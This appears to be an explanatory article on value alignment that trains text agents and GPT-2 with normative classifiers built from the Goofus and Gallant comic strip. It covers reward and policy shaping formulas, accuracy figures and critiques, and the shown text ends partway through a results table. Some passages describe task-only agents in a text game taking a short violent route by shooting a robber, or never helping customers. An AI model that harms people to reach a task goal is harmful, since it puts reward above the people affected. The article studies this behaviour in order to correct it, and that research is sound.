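# Training language-model agents toward ethical preferences with normative classifiers

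## What a normative classifier is and how its verdict enters training

A normative classifier is a model that takes a short description of behaviour and outputs how far that behaviour follows or breaks a given society's norms. Since 2019 researchers have used such classifiers to train language models, as well as agents that play games or carry out tasks through written commands. Designers usually train a task agent on a score that measures its progress but not whether it steals or breaks a promise along the way. The classifier adds a second training signal, which researchers hope will lead the agent to prefer acceptable ways of completing the task.

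### Norms, sentiment and moral truth

*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian et al., 2019) defines normativity as behaviour that conforms to expected societal norms and contracts. Normativity is therefore always relative to a group. Some households expect guests to take off their shoes at the door and others find the habit odd, so a classifier can only be right or wrong about shoes relative to one of them. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li et al., 2020) adds that a non-normative act fails to meet standards that the other members of the group share, but need not be immoral or worthless.

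The classifier's verdict is therefore a claim about what a society expects. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) places the approach within descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right or wrong, and limits it to the people for whom the norms hold. The verdict does not show whether those people are right. A classifier that perfectly captured the norms of the 1920s would label as acceptable much that most people now find shameful.

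Toxicity is narrower than non-normativity. Toxic language breaks norms, but a politely worded sentence can also describe non-normative behavior, such as a man forging his friend's signature. Sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, is a different property. A sentence about a man who confesses and repays his victims may be full of unhappy words and still describe exemplary conduct. Peng and colleagues ran a normative classifier and a standard sentiment lexicon over 600 sentences, half from science-fiction plot summaries and half from a language model. The two labels conflicted in 46.92% of cases. Errors by both tools must account for some of these conflicts, but the rate is high enough to make sentiment a poor substitute for normativity.

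### From a sentence to a verdict

Consider the sentence "He finished his chores before playing", which Al Nahian and colleagues use as an example. The classifier converts the words into a vector of numbers, and its last layer turns that vector into two scores, $L_{\text{norm}}$ and $L_{\neg\text{norm}}$, one for each class. These scores are called logits, and each can be any real number. A function called the softmax converts them into a probability:

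$$P(\text{norm}) = \frac{e^{L_{\text{norm}}}}{e^{L_{\text{norm}}} + e^{L_{\neg\text{norm}}}}$$

If the chores sentence gets logits of 2 for normative and −1 for non-normative, its probability of being normative is about 0.95. This is above the 0.5 cut-off, so the classifier labels it "normative".

Training can use the classifier's logits, probability or label. A label discards the classifier's confidence, so a borderline case counts as much as a clear violation such as murder. Logits keep the confidence but have no fixed scale, which makes them hard to combine with other scores. Some classifiers also have a third class for neutral behaviour. Much of what an agent does, such as walking to a desk, is morally neutral, and a two-class classifier has to label it either acceptable or unacceptable.

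### Agents that act in text

OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation* describes reinforcement learning as the study of agents that learn by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. For a language-model agent, the observation and action are both text. For example, a text game prints "You are behind the counter. A customer is waiting", and the agent responds with "stamp form". The observation leaves out much of the game world, so the agent has to act on partial information, often for a hundred steps or more.

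Agents differ in where their commands come from. Al Nahian and colleagues gave their agent a list of the commands the game would accept at that moment, and a network picked one. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) had a language model propose commands and a separate network choose among them. Some such narrowing is hard to avoid in a large game because there are so many possible actions. The adventure game *Zork I* has around $10^{14}$ per step, according to *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). In more recent work, a single language model writes the action itself.

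The environment provides the task reward, which depends only on progress in the task. The normative reward comes from the classifier's judgement of the action. Al Nahian and colleagues illustrate the split with a post office robot that receives task reward for each form it stamps but none for helping a customer. Because the two rewards are separate, the task designer can specify the job without also having to write rules for good manners.

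### How such an agent learns

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. In a trained network it takes the form $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ given the network's weights $\theta$. When the agent picks from a list, the network gives every action a logit and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities, just as in the classifier. Training aims to raise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

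$$R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

The value of a situation is the return that the agent can expect from there on, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Q-learning trains a network to estimate $Q$ and favours the actions with high estimates. After each step it computes an error,

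$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a) - Q(s_t, a_t),$$

and adjusts the network to shrink it. The first two terms are the reward just received plus the best estimate for what follows, and the last is the old estimate. Through this correction a reward at the end of a task gradually raises the scores of the actions that led up to it.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the direction in which to move the weights:

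$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The sum runs over a batch of $N$ steps, and the advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better an action turned out than expected in that situation. A positive advantage raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it. Actor-critic methods use an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the values needed to compute the advantage.

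A single large update can wreck a policy. The method that Schulman and colleagues propose, known as PPO, limits the damage by tracking the ratio $w_t$ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximising the average over the batch of

$$\min\left(w_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing once a good action is 1.2 times as likely as before. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The version with no restraint averaged −0.39, largely because its score collapsed on one task.

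PPO needs a critic, and for a large language model the critic is typically another network of the same size. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) that does without one. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets it out, the model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

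$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Four answers with rewards 0.52, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.50 get the same advantages, so when the reward is a moral score, a classifier that separates the answers slightly affects training as strongly as one that separates them clearly. If all four scores are equal, the model learns nothing from the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also points out that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same value, so a verdict on one bad sentence applies to the whole answer.

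### Four places for the verdict

The post-office clerk can stamp a form, help the customer at the counter or shout at him to go away. A classifier that labels helping as good and shouting as bad can influence the clerk's training at four points.

The first is the loss, the quantity that a network minimises in training. Peng and colleagues worked with a language model, so here the clerk is a character in a story. When the classifier labels a generated sentence non-normative, their method adds a penalty proportional to the sentence's ordinary word-prediction loss. If that loss is 3.0 and the penalty's strength is 0.5, the total rises to 4.5 for a sentence in which the clerk shouts and stays at 3.0 for one in which he helps. Al Nahian and colleagues tried a version of this loss augmentation on their game-playing agents and report that training generally had trouble converging on a stable policy.

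Reward shaping changes what the agent earns. The obvious formula is a weighted sum, $R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{norm}}$. Let stamping pay 1 in task reward and helping pay 1 in normative reward. The clerk then does better at any given moment by stamping if $\lambda$ is below 1 and by helping if it is above, so a small change in one setting can turn a clerk who ignores every customer into one who never stamps a form. Al Nahian and colleagues consider such sums hard to tune, and warn that the resulting compromise may be neither normative nor able to do the job. They multiply instead:

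$$R = R_{\text{task}} \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}})$$

Multiplying the task reward by the classifier's verdict can favor a decent way of earning that reward over a nasty one, but it cannot reward kindness outside the task. Helping earns the clerk no task reward, so the product is zero whatever the verdict.

Policy shaping leaves the reward unchanged and uses the verdict to adjust the agent's action scores, or logits, when it chooses an action. Al Nahian and colleagues multiply each action's logit by the same difference, $L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}}$. Suppose the clerk's network gives stamping a logit of 2.0 and helping 1.5, and the classifier's differences are 0.5 and 1.5. The new logits are 1.0 and 2.25, and the probability of helping (ignoring shouting) rises from 38% to 78%. However, the result depends on the sign of the logits. Logits of −2.0 and −2.5 give the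 same initial policy, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but multiplying them gives −1.0 and −3.75, and the probability of helping falls to 6%.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by subtracting. Their agent learns by Q-learning, and they lower an action's score by a fixed amount if the classifier's immorality score exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - k \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[f_{\text{immoral}}(a) > \tau\right]$$

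The bracketed term equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They set $k$ to 10, which is large enough to effectively ban any action that meets the condition. The clerk will therefore hardly ever shout, but he has no more reason to help than before, because stamping a form while someone waits is not immoral enough to cross the threshold.

The last place the verdict can enter is the training data for the model that proposes the agent's candidate actions. Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained a small language model to propose commands, using transcripts of people and expert programs playing other games. A much larger moral model scored each example, and the example's weight in training was $1 - P(\text{bad})$. An example of a player shouting at a customer, scored at 0.9, counts for a tenth of its normal weight, while an example of helping, scored at 0.05, keeps 95%. The small model then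 seldom proposes shouting, so an agent that picks among its proposals seldom has that option. The weight acts on a loss, as in the work of Peng and colleagues, but this training, called action distillation, ends before the agent starts to learn the game.

### What a classifier saves and what it passes on

The older way to train well-behaved agents is to have people demonstrate the task properly, so that the agent can imitate them or infer what they value. Frazier and colleagues point out that lessons from a demonstration often fail to carry over to other situations, and that collecting enough demonstrations takes time, during which an agent that is already acting may do harm. They add that it is hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. Having humans rate every action is also expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues regard feedback that dense as unrealistic for training.

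Developers can train a classifier once, offline, on labelled sentences unrelated to the eventual task, and then apply it to scenarios as different as a post office and a bank robbery. The classifier then serves as a normative prior, a bias toward acceptable actions that the agent has before it learns anything about the task. Hendrycks and colleagues write that agents should not have to discover by trial and error that murder is bad. If the prior acts on the agent's choice of action, it works from the first step.

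The main worry is that the agent inherits the classifier's flaws. The moral model that Hendrycks and colleagues used correctly answered only 63.4% of a hard set of everyday moral questions. Training may well make such errors worse than this figure suggests, because a reward based on the classifier's verdict steers the agent toward repeating any action the classifier wrongly approves. Many errors come from missing context. "He took the money from the drawer" could describe a thief or a clerk closing up for the night, and Frazier and colleagues concede that their classifier considers nothing outside the sentence. Al Nahian and colleagues also found that different descriptions of the same action could receive opposite verdicts, and that the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

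A classifier free of such errors would still pass on the norms of its source. The classifier built by Al Nahian and colleagues learned its norms from a comic strip for American children. Retraining it on another society's texts is possible in principle, but they admit that suitable collections are uncommon. Frazier and colleagues point out that anyone who swaps the labels gets a model that pushes other systems toward breaking norms.

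## A comic-strip classifier and the fine-tuning of GPT-2

Frazier and colleagues trained their 2019 classifier on a comic strip from an American children's magazine. A year later, Peng and colleagues used the classifier's outputs to fine-tune GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2's only task was to write the next sentence of a story, which makes this the simplest setting for seeing how a normative penalty affects a model.

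### The corpus and its labels

Training a classifier requires examples of behaviour already labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. Stories are full of both, but authors seldom spell out the norms because they assume readers know them. Stories for small children are an exception, and *Goofus and Gallant* is an extreme one. The strip began in 1940 and has run in the magazine *Highlights* since 1946. Each instalment shows two boys in similar everyday situations. Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so the boy's name serves as the label and nobody has to annotate the examples.

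The pairing also helps because, if both boys ride the bus, a classifier can't do well just by associating buses with bad behaviour.

Frazier and colleagues used only strips from 1995 to 2017, because conventions had changed so much since the older ones. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns, since a classifier could otherwise label sentences by the name "Goofus" alone. The strips yielded 1,387 sentences, half for training and half for testing.

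The label depends on which boy the sentence describes, not on what he does. This usually makes no difference, but in one strip a boy tells his father that he thinks he has broken the camera, and apologizes. Breaking the camera was bad and owning up was good, yet the sentence gets a single label. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) mention this sentence as one that their classifier struggles with.

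### Accuracy on the comic

Frazier and colleagues compared four kinds of network. Two, a recurrent network and a convolutional one, learned the task more or less from scratch and classified 68.7% and 75.4% of the test sentences correctly. The other two, BERT and XLNet, had already been trained on large amounts of general text. They represent each word by a vector that depends on the words around it, which helps when the same verb can describe a kindness or an offence. BERT did best, improving from 61.4% accuracy without any training on the comic to 90.8% after six passes through roughly 690 sentences.

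Twenty people who labelled sentences from the strip agreed with the cartoonists only 81.8% of the time. BERT's higher score doesn't show that it understands manners better than people do, because it had trained on hundreds of sentences from the same strip and could learn how the writers phrase things as well as what they approve of. The participants were also asked an odd question, whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, which came from the protocol that Frazier and colleagues used for their other two collections of text. Behaviour can break a norm without surprising anyone, as when a child grabs the last biscuit.

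### Transfer to plot summaries

Frazier and colleagues also tested their classifier on two collections unrelated to *Goofus and Gallant*, because a classifier that works only on that comic strip is of little use as a prior. The first, *Plotto*, is a 1928 handbook that offers writers some 1,462 ready-made plot points. In one, a man learns that his friend is accused of a crime and tries to prove the friend's innocence. Frazier and colleagues removed the overtly racist and misogynistic entries, which left 900. For the second collection, they extracted 800 events from fan-written summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*.

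Five crowd workers labelled each item. Frazier and colleagues dropped a *Plotto* item if more than one worker dissented and a science-fiction item if any did, which left 555 *Plotto* items and 445 science-fiction items. The remaining labels are probably reliable, but the filter removed about 40% of the items, the ones people disagree about, so the accuracies below are for the easier cases.

| Model | Comic | *Plotto*, comic training only | *Plotto*, with extra training | Science fiction, comic training only | Science fiction, with extra training |
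|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 68.7% | 63.6% | 73.7% | 51.1% | 64.1% |
| Convolutional network | 75.4% | 52.5% | 74.8% | 52.1% | 64.6% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 74.1% | 83.8% | 65.0% | 87.4% |
| XLNet | 84.6% | 54.3% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 83.9% |
| Always the commoner label (calculated) | 51% | 74% | 74% | 63% | 63% |

The last row isn't in the paper, but it can be calculated from the other figures. On *Plotto*, BERT with comic training only had a recall of 0.535, so it found 53.5% of the normative sentences. Its precision was 0.494, so about half of the sentences it labelled normative were normative. For every normative sentence, it therefore made 0.465 misses and 0.548 false alarms, or about 1.01 errors in total. It misclassified 25.9% of the test set, so about 26% of the test sentences must have been normative.

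A program that labelled every *Plotto* sentence non-normative would be right 74% of the time, as often as BERT. The comparison is a little unfair to BERT, since such a program would provide no information. The Matthews correlation coefficient corrects for this. It is 0 for a classifier whose labels are unrelated to the truth and 1 for a perfect one. BERT scored 0.338 on *Plotto* and 0.381 on science fiction. After some extra training on labelled examples from each collection, its scores rose to 0.544 and 0.747.

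The numbers support a weaker claim than the strong prior that Frazier and colleagues see even in the results without extra training. BERT learns something from the comic that carries over to other stories, but anyone who wants to rely on its classifications in a new setting should collect some labels there first.

### Pictures and principles

In their 2025 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues extend the corpus with 819 images from strips dated 2001 to 2017, and they label the principle behind each illustrated action.

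Trained on 832 of the 1,387 sentences, BERT classified 94.05% of the remaining 555 correctly. A standard sentiment classifier scored 62.46% on the same sentences, which is further evidence that good behaviour differs from positive wording.

On the illustrated part of the corpus, an image classifier had an accuracy of 72.26%, BERT with only the text 72.90%, and a network that combined text and images 76.77%. The test set had 164 items, so the combined network classified about six more correctly than BERT did, which is weak evidence that the pictures help.

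It is also strange that BERT dropped from 94% to 73% when it used only the text of the illustrated strips. It still had 655 training sentences, and the 2019 classifier had reached 90.8% with only slightly more. Al Nahian and colleagues mention the additional text in the larger set, but a shortage of data can hardly account for most of a 21-point gap. The sentences or the training setup must also have differed in a way that affected the result.

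The label "non-normative" gives no reason for the judgment, a limitation that the principle labels address. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022), annotators described in their own words the norm that a character upheld or violated. Free descriptions vary too much to serve as classes, so Al Nahian and colleagues used a fixed list for the 2025 corpus. They started from a published taxonomy of 54 human values and kept the 27 that an existing value classifier found in the strip.

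In the first attempt, 150 crowd workers labelled 400 illustrated actions, with three workers labelling each action. Agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If Gallant studies before he watches television, for example, one worker might label the scene as responsibility and another as obedience, and both could defend their choice because he is being responsible and also doing as he is told.

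Al Nahian and colleagues then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a written description of each scene, the action, and whether the action followed or violated a norm, and asked it for at least two principles from the list. They ran each query five times and kept the most frequent answers. When people reviewed 100 of these labels, they agreed with at least one of the two principles in 93% of cases and with both in 61%. The reviewers had an easier task than the crowd workers, because they only had to approve or reject two suggestions rather than choose from all 27 principles.

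A BERT classifier trained on these labels picked the main principle 52.90% of the time, and one of the two principles 74.84% of the time. Adding the scene description did not help. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only about 19% for the main principle, which suggests BERT did well on a few common principles and badly on the rest. A designer who used a classifier this weak to penalise dishonesty more heavily than untidiness would often penalise the wrong fault.

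### Whose norms the comic records

The corpus records what the editors of one American magazine wanted children to learn. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that its values are Western and specifically American. They are also the values of a particular period. An essay on the history site Bunk, whose author read decades of strips at the Library of Congress, calls the panels "remarkable windows into history". In strips from the 1950s, Goofus cried when he was hurt and Gallant held back his tears, so a classifier trained on the early strips might well have learned that boys shouldn't cry. Since about 2000, Gallant has talked about his feelings, and neither boy spends much time outdoors without an adult.

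Al Nahian and colleagues argue that the strip can give a clear signal despite the small corpus, because its writers designed each instalment to teach a specific lesson. Much larger collections of moral judgments exist, but some come from forums such as Reddit and inherit the biases of the people who post there. This is a fair defence of the labels, but it doesn't address coverage, since a strip about children's manners offers few examples that resemble forgery or a space battle. That may be one reason the classifier transferred so poorly without extra training.

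### The penalty on GPT-2

GPT-2 writes by predicting the next token (roughly, a word), adding it to the text and predicting again. It learned to do this from text scraped from the internet, so it readily continues a story with theft or cruelty. Peng and colleagues tried to make such continuations rarer, using the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million weights.

The approach adapts earlier work in which OpenAI tuned GPT-2 to human preferences. OpenAI collected human judgments during training, which made the system far more complex. The people comparing summaries also took a shortcut, often picking the one that copied from the original because this was quick to check. A classifier trained in advance removes the need to collect judgments during training, but nobody corrects it as the model's writing changes.

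Training proceeds in rounds. GPT-2 receives a prompt from a story and writes a continuation $s$. The classifier labels it, with $C(s) = 1$ for normative and $C(s) = 0$ for non-normative. The method then computes a penalty,

$$u(s) = \rho\,\beta\,\bigl(1 - C(s)\bigr) \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the ordinary prediction loss on the $j$-th of $n$ words. This loss is called cross-entropy, and it is large when the model gives the target word a low probability. The method adds the penalty to the cross-entropy, adjusts the network to reduce the total, and starts the next round with the same prompts. An accepted sentence has $1 - C(s) = 0$ and therefore no penalty.

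The constant $\rho$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and Peng and colleagues give no value for it. The factor $\beta$ weakens the penalty as training goes on:

$$\beta = 1 - 0.05\,i$$

Here $i$ is the round number, so the penalty is at half strength by round 10 and disappears at round 20. This makes sense if the early rounds produce most of the benefit, because a strong penalty on the same few prompts could eventually do more harm than good.

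Suppose the mean word loss is 3.0, $\rho$ is 2, and training has reached the fourth round. Then $\beta = 0.8$, and a rejected sentence receives a penalty of $2 \times 0.8 \times 3.0 = 4.8$. Its total loss is 7.8, while an accepted sentence with the same word loss stays at 3.0.

Peng and colleagues tuned only a small part of the network. The weights that make GPT-2 write about theft also encode its grammar and vocabulary, which many rounds of training on the same prompts could easily damage. Keeping most of the weights fixed limits the damage but also limits how much the model's behaviour can change.

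### Which way the penalty pushes

A higher loss for rejected sentences sounds like a punishment, but training follows the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would alter it. The size of the loss alone settles nothing. The classifier works on the finished sentence, and an infinitesimal change to GPT-2's weights does not change a sentence that it has already written. The label therefore has no gradient with respect to the weights, and $C(s)$ acts as a constant. If the cross-entropy is the mean word loss, as in the example, the gradient of the total is

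$$\nabla_\theta L(s) = \bigl(1 + \rho\,\beta\,(1 - C(s))\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \text{CE}(s).$$

In the example, the bracketed term equals 2.6 for a rejected sentence and 1 for an accepted one. The penalty makes the update 2.6 times as large but doesn't change its direction. Whether this makes the rejected sentence less likely depends on the target words in the cross-entropy.

In a simplified example, GPT-2 has to finish "He found a wallet and…" with only two possible next words, "kept" at 60% and "returned" at 40%. It writes "kept", and the classifier rejects the sentence. If the target is the word GPT-2 has just written, reducing the loss makes "kept" more likely. With a step size of 0.1 on the two logits, an update would raise its probability to about 62% without the penalty and to 65% with it, so the penalty would reinforce the output it is supposed to discourage.

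Now suppose that the target comes from a human-written story in which the man returned the wallet. The same penalised update lowers the probability of "kept" to about 52%. The classifier's verdict now determines how strongly GPT-2 imitates the human version, with stronger imitation where GPT-2's own version broke a norm. This helps only if the human version is more normative. *Plotto* would be a poor source of targets, because about three quarters of its labelled plot points are non-normative.

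Peng and colleagues refer to "ground truth" words but don't define them for a sentence that the model has just generated, and their paper doesn't link to code that would clarify the definition. They describe the method as a policy-gradient technique with rewards and punishments. In an ordinary policy gradient, a bad outcome has a negative advantage, which reverses the direction of the update. The multiplier in the printed formula is never negative, so it can't reverse the update. Peng and colleagues don't mention this discrepancy, and their actual code may have worked differently.

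Human readers found fewer norm violations after the training, so it is unlikely that the training simply reinforced rejected sentences. The experiments don't show how much of this improvement came from the classifier, and if the targets were human-written text, some of it could have come from imitation. A run with $\rho = 0$ and everything else unchanged would separate the two effects.

### What changed in the generated text

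Before relying on the classifier, Peng and colleagues compared its labels for generated text with those of crowd workers. The labels agreed between 81% and 90% of the time, depending on the data set. This is better than guessing, but by less than it may seem, because nearly three quarters of the sentences in both *Plotto* and science fiction shared a label before the training. A program that always gave that label would have been right about 73% of the time. The classifier also mislabels between one sentence in ten and one in five, so the training penalizes some harmless continuations and fails to penalize some nasty ones.

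Peng and colleagues then had people label GPT-2's output from before and after the fine-tuning. The human labels matter because a drop in non-normative text would be weak evidence if measured by the same classifier that set the penalty. Besides *Plotto* and the science-fiction summaries, they used ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life.

| Source of the prompts | Sentences labelled (approximate) | Non-normative before | Non-normative after | Relative reduction |
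|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | 50 | 58.5% | 22.6% | 61% |
| *Plotto* | 50 | 72.9% | 53.1% | 27% |
| Science fiction | 300 | 26.6% | 18.3% | 31% |

All three shares fell, but the evidence is strongest for ROCStories. Assuming the sentences are independent samples, the 36-point drop on ROCStories has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The drop on *Plotto* is 20 points, with a margin of about 19. The science-fiction drop is only 8 points, but the larger sample reduces the margin to about 7. The two smaller effects are probably real, though either could be close to zero.

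Even after training, more than half of the *Plotto* continuations broke a norm. This isn't surprising, since many of the book's plot points begin with a crime or a deception, and such stories are hard to continue without breaking a norm. Everyday stories leave more room for a decent ending. Users need the method most when a prompt already points toward bad behaviour, but it seems to work best when the prompt doesn't.

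A model can also reduce its share of non-normative sentences by writing badly, because a meaningless sentence describes no offence. Peng and colleagues therefore also needed a measure of fluency, and they report perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per word. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely words at each step. A sharp rise after training would suggest that the penalty had damaged the model's fluency. Perplexity does little to detect dull writing, however, since a model that predicts ordinary sentences well can still write stories in which nothing happens.

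The penalty uses only a 0 or a 1 from the classifier, so the method can use any binary classifier. Peng and colleagues also tried it with toxicity and sentiment classifiers. These variants show that the technique isn't limited to norms, but neither can replace the normative version, because toxicity is narrower than non-normativity and sentiment is a different property.

These results all come from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and concern what it writes about rather than how it acts. GPT-2 gained nothing by describing a theft, but an agent with a task to complete may do better by stealing. The normative signal then has to compete with the task reward, as it did when Al Nahian and colleagues used the comic-strip classifier to shape the behaviour of game-playing agents.

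## Two rewards in three small text worlds

In 2021 Al Nahian and colleagues used the comic-strip classifier to train agents in three short text games they had built. They trained the same kind of agent in each game, first on task reward alone and then on task reward combined with the classifier's output in several ways. The classifier had been trained only on *Goofus and Gallant*, with no labels from the games, although it had performed poorly on new stories when it wasn't given labels from them. Ammanabrolu and colleagues later called this study one of the two closest in spirit to their own.

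### Three kinds of conflict

The games run on TextWorld, a framework for generating text adventures. They are tiny, with 36 kinds of command across all three, from "go north" to "shoot robbers".

In Playground World, the player has teammates and can finish the game with neutral commands alone. Along the way, it can help the others and pay attention in a meeting, or interrupt people and make fun of them. None of this changes the task reward, so an agent trained on the task alone has no reason to be either kind or rude.

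In Superhero World, the agent has to find out about a bank robbery and then stop it. It gets a small reward for each part and an equal one for finishing. It can beat the informant or do him a favour, and it can shoot the robber or talk him into surrendering. Al Nahian and colleagues deliberately made the violent route shorter. The agent loses the game if it goes to the wrong bank or lets the robber escape.

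In Clerk World, the post office, the agent earns a small reward for stamping any of the ten forms lying around and a larger one for completing the job, which requires only some of them. The agent can also aid or question the customers and a co-worker. Each time it does so, the game cancels the reward for a randomly chosen form to represent the clerk's lost working time. The agent can still stamp that form but earns nothing for it. Clerk World has no obviously bad actions, so it tests only how much of its own score the agent will give up to be helpful.

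### Describing an action to the classifier

The classifier had learned from full sentences about two boys, so a command such as "stamp" or "aid" gave it very little to judge. Al Nahian and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers to write three longer descriptions for each command, and the game picked one at random each time. They used crowd workers because a researcher who knows which actions are supposed to be bad can easily reveal the answer in the wording. "He viciously shoots the robber," for example, would almost guarantee the desired verdict.

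This removed one source of bias but added noise. The workers sometimes used charged words to describe innocent commands such as "go", "wait" and "look". The classifier also seldom gave a strong rating where one might expect it, even for shooting the robbers.

### Multiplying the reward

All the agents use an actor-critic method, and the baseline agent learns from task reward alone.

GG-pos, named after Goofus and Gallant, multiplies the task reward by the classifier's logit for "normative":

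$$R = R_{\text{task}} \times L_{\text{norm}}$$

GG-pos is the simplest of the methods, but it ignores the classifier's non-normative logit. Logits of 2 for normative and −1 for non-normative give the same probability as logits of 5 and 2, but GG-pos would give a reward of 2 in the first case and 5 in the second. It would also give a reward of 1 to an action with logits of 1 and 3, which the classifier rates as probably non-normative.

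GG-mix multiplies the task reward by the difference, $L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}}$, which avoids both problems. If the classifier scores the two labels equally, the difference is zero and the agent receives no reward for the step. If it scores "non-normative" higher, the difference is negative and a task reward becomes a penalty.

This formula suits Superhero World well. Suppose the agent can shoot the robber in two steps or persuade him to surrender in four, with a task reward of 1 either way and a discount of 0.9 per step. On task reward alone, shooting is worth 0.81 and persuasion 0.66, so the agent learns to shoot. If the classifier's difference is −0.5 for shooting and 1.5 for persuasion, multiplying by it makes shooting worth −0.41 and persuasion 0.98. Even if both differences were positive, the agent would still learn to persuade as long as the difference for persuasion were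 about a quarter larger, which would offset the two extra steps.

The calculation assumes that the reward arrives on the step being judged. Most steps in a text game earn no task reward, so multiplying the reward by the verdict gives zero. If the agent beats the informant on one step and collects the reward for his information on the next, neither GG-pos nor GG-mix penalises the beating, because both apply the verdict on the second, innocent step to that reward.

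For the same reason, neither method can reward the clerk for helping, and in Clerk World helping also cancels the payment for a form. An agent that maximises either reward should therefore never help anyone, unless the classifier penalises stamping forms so heavily that losing a payment is an advantage.

### Rescaling the actor's logits

GG-shaped uses policy shaping, which began as a way to feed a human trainer's preferences into small agents that kept their estimates in a table. Al Nahian and colleagues replaced the trainer with the classifier and applied the idea to an actor-critic agent, which they say nobody had done before for value alignment. At each step, the classifier reads a description of every available command, not just of the chosen one, and the agent multiplies the command's logit by the verdict:

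$$L'_a = L_a \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}})$$

The verdict can therefore change the clerk's logit for aiding a customer even though aiding earns nothing.

The formula has a flaw that Al Nahian and colleagues don't discuss. When an action's logit is negative, an unfavourable verdict from the classifier produces a higher value than a favourable one. For example, a logit of −1 gives −2 when multiplied by a favourable verdict of +2, and +2 when multiplied by an unfavourable verdict of −2.

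Suppose the actor assigns equal probability to shooting the robber and persuading him, and the verdicts are −2 and +2. Both commands could have a logit of 1, 0 or −1, since adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output.

| Actor's logit for both commands | New logit, shoot | New logit, persuade | Probability of shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
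| −1 | 2 | −2 | 98% |

The three actors have identical preferences before the shaping and very different ones afterwards. In general, if $v_a$ is the verdict on an action and the network adds a constant $c$ to every logit, then

$$(L_a + c)\,v_a = L_a v_a + c\,v_a.$$

A constant that used to have no effect now sets the strength of the moral signal, and reverses the signal if it is negative. The formula doesn't fix the constant's sign. The network learns its logits from task reward alone, so nothing in training specifically keeps them positive.

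This objection applies to the formula as printed in 2021. Al Nahian and colleagues said they would release their code on full publication, and code that kept the logits positive would not have the problem. GG-shaped agents reportedly behaved better than the baseline in all three worlds, which suggests that the reversal didn't dominate in practice.

Al Nahian and colleagues also write that a designer can adjust how often the agent behaves normatively by scaling the classifier's output. This works in the intended direction when the logits are positive. In the earlier example, shaping raised the clerk's probability of helping from 38% to 78%. Doubling the classifier's output raises it to 92%, and halving the output gives 65%. Setting the output to zero should restore the original 38%, but it gives 50%, because every logit is then zero and the clerk chooses at random. A classifier that outputs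 zero for every available action would therefore remove the influence of whatever the actor had learned about the task.

### What the agents did

Each agent trained five times in each world: for 4,000 episodes in Playground World, 2,500 in Superhero World and 1,000 in Clerk World. An episode could last up to 100 steps, or 50 in the post office. Comparing the agents by the reward they learned from would have been meaningless, since GG-pos and GG-mix calculate it differently. Al Nahian and colleagues compared the task reward alone, and they also counted actions:

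$$\text{normative share} = \frac{n_{\text{norm}}}{n_{\text{norm}} + n_{\text{task}}}$$

Task actions are those on the shortest route to completing the game. In Superhero World, either normative or non-normative actions can lead to the goal, so the measure there is instead the share of normative actions among the two kinds combined. The agents never saw these labels.

| Agent | Playground World | Superhero World | Clerk World |
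|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learns that normative actions are unnecessary | Prefers the short, violent route | Best task score, no helping |
| GG-pos | About 40% normative actions | Almost always the normative route | Almost no helping |
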